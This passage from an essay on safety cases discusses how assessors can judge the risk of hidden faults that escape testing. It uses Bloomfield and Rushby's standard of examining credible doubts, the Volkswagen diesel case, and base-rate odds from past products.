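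Bloomfield and Rushby set a standard for safety cases that fits this reasonably well. Developers must find and examine all *credible* doubts until they are confident that any that remain would not change the decision. The hard part is deciding which doubts are credible. Bloomfield and Rushby also expect developers to understand almost completely how the system works and what its hazards are, which is one way to justify a low prior for a hidden fault. For example, an engineer who can explain why a braking system has no access to the date has good reason to think the story about Tuesdays is unlikely.

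Without that understanding, assessors have to look for less direct evidence. They can ask whether the product has any means of telling a test from real use, as a car's software plainly did and a steel beam doesn't. They can also ask whether anyone, or any process of selection, would have favoured faults that escape the tests. A company that profits from passing has a motive to cheat, and even an honest team that repairs only the faults its tests reveal tends to be left with the ones they miss.

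Past experience helps too, though it probably understates the risk. Suppose that 1,000 similar products passed the same tests, and 5 were later found to have a serious fault the tests had missed. The odds of safety against a hidden fault would then be about 199 to 1, and an assessor could use those odds for the next product that passes. But the other 995 include any products whose faults nobody has discovered yet. For example, a regulator compiling such a record in 2013 would have counted Volkswagen's diesels as free of serious faults.
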